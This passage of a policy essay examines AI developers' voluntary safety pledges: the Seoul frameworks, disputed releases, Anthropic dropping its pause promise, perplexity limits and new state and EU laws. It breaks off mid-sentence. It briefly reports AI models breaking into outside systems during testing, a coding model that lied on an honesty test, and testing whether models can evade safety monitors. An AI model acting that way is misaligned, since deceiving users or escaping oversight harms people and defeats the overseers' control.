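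| Missed target | Deadline | Law adopted |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from new European cars | 2008 | 2009 |
| eCall | 2009 | 2015 |
| Chemical test data | End of 2004 | 2016 |

No law made the missed targets for food sugar, airline accidents and the two cocoa promises compulsory. Officials responded most quickly to the CO2 target, where they had published the average every year and could see by 2006 that carmakers were going to miss it. The new law regulated the same quantity, so the officials already had years of practice measuring it. But the carmakers had made the voluntary commitment to avoid legislation, and it may have delayed the law by several years. American regulators likewise cited the braking pledge as a reason to refuse a petition for a rule.

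Inaraja Vera also sees a use for voluntary programmes once a law exists, because new laws often exempt existing activities or give them extra time. The eCall law, for instance, applied only to new types of vehicle, so a pledge could have covered models already on sale. But his main examples are programmes for farmland, water and contaminated sites, some of which pay participants. A carmaker gets no such payment for fitting eCall to an existing model, so it has less reason to volunteer.

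## Which dated safety pledges have AI developers made, and did they keep them?

AI developers have made one large pledge with a deadline. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model poses them, before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Eleven of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, and a twelfth replaced its draft with a fuller version that August. The other eight had not published one by the end of 2025.

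The companies also made an open-ended promise to follow their frameworks, and they have done worse at keeping it. In 2026 a watchdog group accused three of them of evading or ignoring their own rules, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop work if it could not make a model safe.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral AI, the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

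The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Each company's framework was to set out:

- risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, with examples and an account of how the company chose them
- the safeguards that would keep risks below those levels
- what the company would do if a model reached a threshold, which in the extreme meant not developing or deploying the model at all.

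An outsider can easily check whether a company published a document by a given date, but the rest of the pledge is much harder to check. Each company sets its own thresholds, which may be based on capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. The text does not name a verifier or specify any consequence for failure. Companies may also withhold details that would reveal too much commercial information, and may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

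The British government already had reason to want firmer commitments than those made at its first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Four leading developers had agreed there to let outsiders test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

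### Who published a framework

The best record comes from METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. The table combines METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published a month after the Paris summit, with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
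| Draft in February 2025, full version in August | xAI |
| Related document that METR does not count as a framework | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax were not among the original sixteen signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added signatories as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. IBM's document summarises its existing governance practices, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices.

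The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks technology companies' promises, judged the original sixteen more harshly because it also graded the content of their frameworks. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of them had not fully met the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Meta was among the ten although it had published a framework. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, sorts the same grades into six companies that met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short. These counts fit METR's list, on which ten of the original sixteen had at least a draft in March 2025.

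Some signers still had no framework long after others had published theirs. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including xAI's draft, and the same twelve in December. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, listed Z.ai and Mistral as signers without a framework in July 2026.

This result counts against the idea that companies mostly keep the promises they can carry out alone. A company can write a safety framework without help from customers, suppliers or phone networks, yet two in five signers did not produce one that METR would count. One likely reason is that missing the deadline had no consequences. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that the programme of the Paris summit, where the frameworks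 were due, did not include any follow-up on them. France had shifted the event's focus towards investment and a wider range of topics. By contrast, carmakers in the braking pledge had to report their progress as a percentage every year, and a safety institute published the figures.

Some of the eight may also have seen little need for a framework because they were not building frontier models. That is a fair excuse for a phone maker, but a weaker one for Mistral or Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute included both in its index, choosing companies mainly by how capable their models are and partly to cover each region.

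The pledge probably made some companies act. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so neither needed the deadline. METR's first review, in August 2024, covered those two and Google DeepMind, and its review seven months later covered twelve companies. Cohere published its framework and xAI published a draft in the month of the deadline. Other companies might have copied the leaders anyway, and some expected laws that would require frameworks, but the cluster of frameworks published shortly before the summit suggests that the deadline mattered.

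### What the frameworks left out

A company could publish on time and still leave out what it had promised to include. METR's December 2025 update records which elements each framework contains. The Seoul text required risk thresholds, but only nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

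Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia had the reverse. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had thresholds and both kinds of halt. On a strict reading of "not to develop or deploy", then, six of the twenty signers had published what they promised. A company could reply that refusing to deploy is enough, since the pledge uses "or" rather than "and".

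Even a framework with every element may be too vague to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found commitments so loose that outsiders could not easily predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Some developer has already adopted each of those practices, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science.

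The full version of xAI's framework is worded almost as tentatively as the draft. According to METR's excerpts, the February 2025 draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to make xAI's models safer, while the full version describes ones that the company "may utilize".

### Disputes over whether companies followed their frameworks

Since then, most arguments have been about specific releases. Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project describes three of them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Her group campaigns for stricter rules, but she reports how the companies replied.

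In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures in place might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also work by itself over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

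In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 the company updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that newer model all along. This is plausible, but she does not report that Google confirmed it.

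The dispute over xAI is easier to judge because its framework set a numerical limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing this rule in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

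A developer can tune a model until it just passes a numerical limit, and nobody outside xAI can tell whether that explains the 49%. But anyone could see that 71.9% was over the limit, and xAI could only dispute which models the limit covered. The disputes with OpenAI and Google were about what a phrase meant or which model was running, and the companies held most of the evidence. No independent body could settle any of the three disputes before the release.

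We can't calculate a compliance rate from the three disputed releases. Watchdogs look for violations, so their lists don't include releases that followed the rules. They also don't include breaches that stayed private.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That commitment remained through three revisions, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the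 whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME another reason, saying that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

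Karnofsky's argument deserves more weight than it usually gets. Test results are often borderline when nobody knows exactly how to measure an ability. If finding that a model has the ability means six months of work for the company, even honest staff will tend to find reasons to conclude that it doesn't. They can afford to be candid if the finding leads only to a published risk report, but it is then worth less because no further action has to follow. Another remedy would have been to keep the requirement and have somebody outside the company do the measuring.

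Critics object first to the breach of trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argued that it also weakened every other framework, because a pause that Anthropic would only consider, depending on what its competitors do, gives other companies an excuse to wait as well. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors in expensive training runs would not tolerate anything else.

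Economic models of voluntary pledges predict this pattern. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, and promising one required almost no sacrifice. By early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year, so a pause that lost a tenth of it for three months would have cost about $500 million, not counting customers who left for good. The only penalty for breaking the promise was damage to the company's reputation.

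It is less clear that Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. The commitment lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. But it also commits them not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A policy that lets Anthropic continue because competitors are continuing is hard to reconcile with that. Nobody has shown that Anthropic had reached the point at which it had promised to pause, so it withdrew that promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. It withdrew the promise openly, though, unlike the hundreds of companies whose climate targets disappeared from their reports.

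### Other developers' pauses

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Those four companies were among the six whose frameworks had contained thresholds and both kinds of halt. The institute did not assess the other two, Microsoft and G42.

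Some of the pledges had conditions from the start. In a version of its framework from around the time of the Paris summit, Google warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. Meta promised to restrict access to its riskiest models as far as was "commercially practicable". So part of what the reviewers describe as retreat is people paying more attention to conditions that already existed.

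In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each wanted several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first, which is an example of the free-rider problem.

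### Anthropic's new goals and its six-week delay

Anthropic's Roadmap replaces a rule with a list of tasks. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its goals by launching ambitious "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

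Anthropic itself announced that it had met the first two goals. The company could do both by itself, and both are activities, not levels of safety. Launching a project is like signing up to sponsor a chemical in the EPA's testing programme, where finished data lagged far behind sponsorship. The replacement goals will be a better test if they are specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company has missed them.

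Outside checking of Anthropic has improved a little since February. Version 3.2 of its safety policy, from late April, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic set up the trust to represent the public interest in its governance. But the July 2026 version of the policy is the fourth revision since February, as many as the company made in the previous two and a half years. Such frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to the policy.

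Anthropic's most concrete dated steps came later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced three:

- Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.
- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment.
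- It will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This step has no date.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic held back voluntarily nine months after it had given up its promise to do so, which is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But nobody outside the company could have required this delay or can require another. The effect is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Outsiders also have no ready way to see when a company starts a training run, so they will have to take its word that it waited.

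### Pledges without a date

Most of the industry's other promises have no deadline at all.

| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 | None | Nobody appointed |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 | February 2025 for the framework; none for following it | Nobody appointed |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 | None reported | Internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee |
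| Paris Call (November 2026) | 10 | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |

In 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined later. The promises included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publishing what the models can and can't do. The companies said they would act immediately and keep the promises until laws covered the same issues, but they did not have to report on their progress.

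The accord of 29 September 2026 followed a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who described it as "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

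As written, the accord provides for better checking than any earlier AI pledge. Its auditors are to judge whether the controls work, whereas the auditors of the chemical industry's code checked only procedures. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and neither Basu nor Mascellino mentions a date by which the auditors must start or a duty to publish what they find. If the findings stay with the board, the public will know only that an audit took place. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

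Six weeks later, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies, while Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A company could keep the testing promise without allowing any tests if it decided that outside testing was not appropriate for any of its models. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

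### What the scores measure

Researchers can still score an undated pledge, but they have to decide what counts as keeping it. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues did this for the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then checked them against what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

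The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Except for the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the eleven also develop few models themselves, so the promise hardly applied to them. The true compliance rate is therefore probably higher than 53%, though nobody can tell by how much. The study also can't show what the pledge changed, because it has no scores from before 2023 or for companies that didn't make it. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and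 they may simply have the largest safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader and depends more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows the results alongside the Seoul pledge. Overall scores use the American grading scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

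| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
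| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Z.ai signed in Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical. Mistral signed but scored lower than DeepSeek, which did not. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but signing without a framework seems to be a poor guide to how a company behaves. The promise also left gaps in coverage, since two of the nine developers that the institute considered important enough to grade had never made it.

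The index also lists how fully each of the five published frameworks was in operation more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic's and Meta's were substantially in place, meaning most of the policies and safeguards they describe were working. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still putting theirs into practice. At least for Anthropic, this is based on the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims.

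The institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades, but who signed and who published don't depend on the panel. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their model weights, as it does, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral's framework is missing, since Meta was also releasing its models openly when it signed in Seoul and still published one.

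## Which design features could carry over to AI developers?

AI developers could start publishing results for each company almost immediately, and they could promise actions that outsiders can count, such as sending every new model to an independent tester before release. An outside checker with its own data is harder to arrange because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Near-complete coverage is further off. Nobody has yet found a measure of AI safety that works as well as the share of cars with automatic brakes does for car safety.

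### A result that can be counted

The braking pledge had the clearest measure of any pledge, the share of vehicles built with a particular part that anyone could count on a production line. When the carmakers signed, the brakes already existed and researchers had evidence that they prevented crashes.

AI developers have no equivalent part to install. They disagree about how much risk is intolerable, and each sets its own risk thresholds. Unlike brakes, their safeguards also become less effective when users find ways around them. A company that had a filter blocking requests for help with weapons on every model in January could have much less protection by June.

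Outsiders can still check how many models an independent tester saw before release, how many days a company waited, and whether it published a report. But these measures can mislead, as they did in the EPA's chemical testing programme, where officials counted sponsored chemicals while the data lagged far behind. An AI company could, for example, test every model and ignore the results.

### The search for a common yardstick

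In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure for comparing developers. A model that typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers usually work with its logarithm, which they call loss.

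Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

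This is closer to a pledge that a company could fail than anything in the Seoul text, because it has a number and a duty to stop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

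| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss because loss covers only pretraining. Much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. If the companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scored 12 points higher.

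Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two of Anthropic's worries about such a limit: developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The next model after the pause might then be a bigger jump than the one they postponed.

Comparing companies is hard too. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks closer to the limit although it is no better. OpenAI staff answered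 that this is easy to adjust for, and it probably is, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. But the companies would also need to test on the same text, and somebody would have to keep that text out of their training data.

In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says perplexity is easy to game because a developer near the limit could make its model worse at predicting text while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that doing this deliberately would be simple, but he thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

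Kaplan would replace a single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but less exact. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

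Perplexity could still have a more limited use as a trigger for outside testing. Kaplan himself writes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is weak. A pledge could require a company to bring in outside testers once a model's loss falls below a set level, but a higher loss should never count as proof of safety.

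### Coverage

The braking pledge covered more than 99% of the American market, so almost no carmaker could undercut the signers. AI pledges have narrower coverage, although broad coverage might seem easier to achieve when so few companies can train the most advanced models. The September 2026 accord with the White House has only six signers, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

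Market share is also the wrong measure of coverage for AI. If a carmaker with 1% of sales had refused to fit automatic brakes, about 1% of new cars would have lacked them. But if a developer with 1% of AI use released a model that could help someone make a weapon, the other developers' pledges would offer little protection. The PFOA pledge is a better precedent because eight companies gave up the chemical while others could go on making it.

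Disclosure pledges can start with a few companies, because a company loses little by publishing a report that its rivals don't publish. Pledges to pause probably need more companies from the start, because a company that holds back a model for six months may lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### Interim dates and company-by-company results

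Interim dates are mainly useful when somebody is watching, as officials watched the yearly CO2 averages of new European cars.

AI moves too fast for a timetable like the carmakers', which gave them more than six years between signing and their deadline. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about a year, a gain of 22 points on the index in Kaplan's comparison. A capability target for 2033 would be meaningless or obsolete well before then.

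AI pledges tend to use triggers, such as a promise to act when a model can do a certain thing. A calendar date is fixed, but the company usually decides for itself whether a trigger has been met. Under Anthropic's old policy, for example, staff were under pressure to find that a model had *not* reached the next level. A sensible compromise would be to keep the triggers but require companies to report every six months which ones they tested for and what they found.

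Publishing each company's results is the easiest feature to carry over. The braking table worked because readers could see that Stellantis was at 43%, and AI has few enough developers to fit in a table half that size. AI companies have also begun to publish figures they used to guard. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to release its perplexity data because competitors would see its progress more clearly, and Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks.

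AI developers' published measurements lack common definitions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents' actions, and how it divides up its computing power. Unless other developers adopt the same definitions, readers can follow Anthropic over time but can't rank it against them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this limitation is acceptable at first for perplexity, because the change from one model to the next in the same family matters most. But a company's own trend can also mislead. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

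### An outside checker with its own data

AI has no compulsory public record like the Toxics Release Inventory. Outsiders can test a released model as customers do, but they can't see unreleased models, training runs or internal test results unless the company gives them access.

Some AI companies now let outside groups assess them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

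METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than the PFOA programme, which gave readers the figure "over 85%" with no explanation. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR had access because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Access by invitation is still weaker than a right of entry, since the company can withdraw it when the findings become awkward.

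### What aviation and nuclear power can lend

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply lessons from other industries to AI. They use incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. With some qualifications, they apply these lessons to AI in five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. Their main claim is that industry consortia were key to better safety in both sectors. They think similar bodies could draw on AI companies' expertise without burdening them excessively, and they name two candidates, the Frontier Model Forum and the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute.

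The analogy with older industries is limited first by the lack of past AI disasters to study. Aviation's safety team could start from ten years of investigated crashes, but the worst outcomes that AI companies write about have not happened, so nobody can score a safeguard by how many past cases it would have prevented.

Regulators also backed both industries' voluntary bodies, the FAA for the aviation team and the federal nuclear regulator for INPO. Nuclear operators compete much less than AI developers do, so they lose little by sharing what they learn.

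AI developers could adopt incident reporting now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models reached outside systems during testing, as Mascellino describes. Developers could put those cases in a shared database, protect staff who report honest mistakes, and have an industry team sort the cases by cause, as an aviation industry team did. That would help with the kinds of failure that have already occurred but much less with new kinds. GAO gave the same warning about relying on past crashes in aviation.

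### A rule in waiting, and a handover to law

The best example of a credible threat is the British government's warning to makers of milk drinks that it could tax them. The warning apparently worked because the tax already existed and the government could name who would pay it.

The White House accord contains only a faint threat of regulation. According to Mascellino, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu calls the reference vague, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Those remarks would give a company little reason to comply with the accord to avoid a federal rule.

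California, New York and the EU have gone beyond warning of regulation and made part of the Seoul pledge law, much as the EU did with carmakers' CO2 target. The AI laws regulate something that companies were already doing.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties? | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
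| What happens to the framework? | The company must publish it and follow it | The company must publish it and follow it | Signers of the Code must follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| How fast must they report serious incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
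| From when? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU's arrangement combines a pledge with a law. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way, and signing is a simpler way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments did. Companies must show their framework to the AI Office, but they need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risk.

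At Anthropic's reported revenue of almost $20 billion a year in early 2026, the EU's maximum fine would be around $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, which equals about 26 minutes of Anthropic's sales.

### Do these laws reward thin frameworks?

California's law holds a company to what it wrote, which critics say encourages vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that fails a test more than half the time, and another writes that it "may consider" the result. If both release a model that fails 60% of the time, only the first has broken the law, so it has a reason to weaken its promise at the next revision.

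Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project said that OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated it. OpenAI said it had complied. Its argument that the wording was ambiguous had previously mattered only for its reputation, but under the law it became a legal defence. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law played a part.

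Defenders answer that the law sets a minimum. A large developer must describe its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and explain any material change within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework. Even a company that had published nothing now has a duty it can't avoid with careful wording.

Both sides seem right about different companies. The law should improve the worst frameworks, but it also gives companies with the best ones a reason to weaken them. Regulators could reduce that incentive by specifying a few promises that every framework must contain, in firm language that excludes words like "may".

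Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, is wary of that step. He criticised SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed, but credited SB 53's drafters with respecting technical reality. He argues that lawmakers don't yet know which requirements would make AI safer, and that a statute would lock in their first guess. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Such bodies could change a standard in weeks, while the federal rule on automatic braking will have taken at least eight years from Congress's order to compliance.

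Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an example, and events since then support him on this point. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If the state counts operations as McCandlish does, those models are not "frontier models" under the law. Anthropic would still need a framework as long as it had trained one larger model, but it would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model when it released the smaller ones.

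The weak point in Ball's alternative is its private certifiers, which would compete for developers' business and so have the same reason to be lenient as the laboratories that software vendors pay. His scheme depends on a government willing to withdraw a certifier's authority, and that government would need much of the expertise that Ball doubts it has.

### One Seoul clause, rewritten

The strictest clause in the Seoul text commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can hardly fail this promise, because it sets the thresholds, measures the risks and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A version that it could fail might read:

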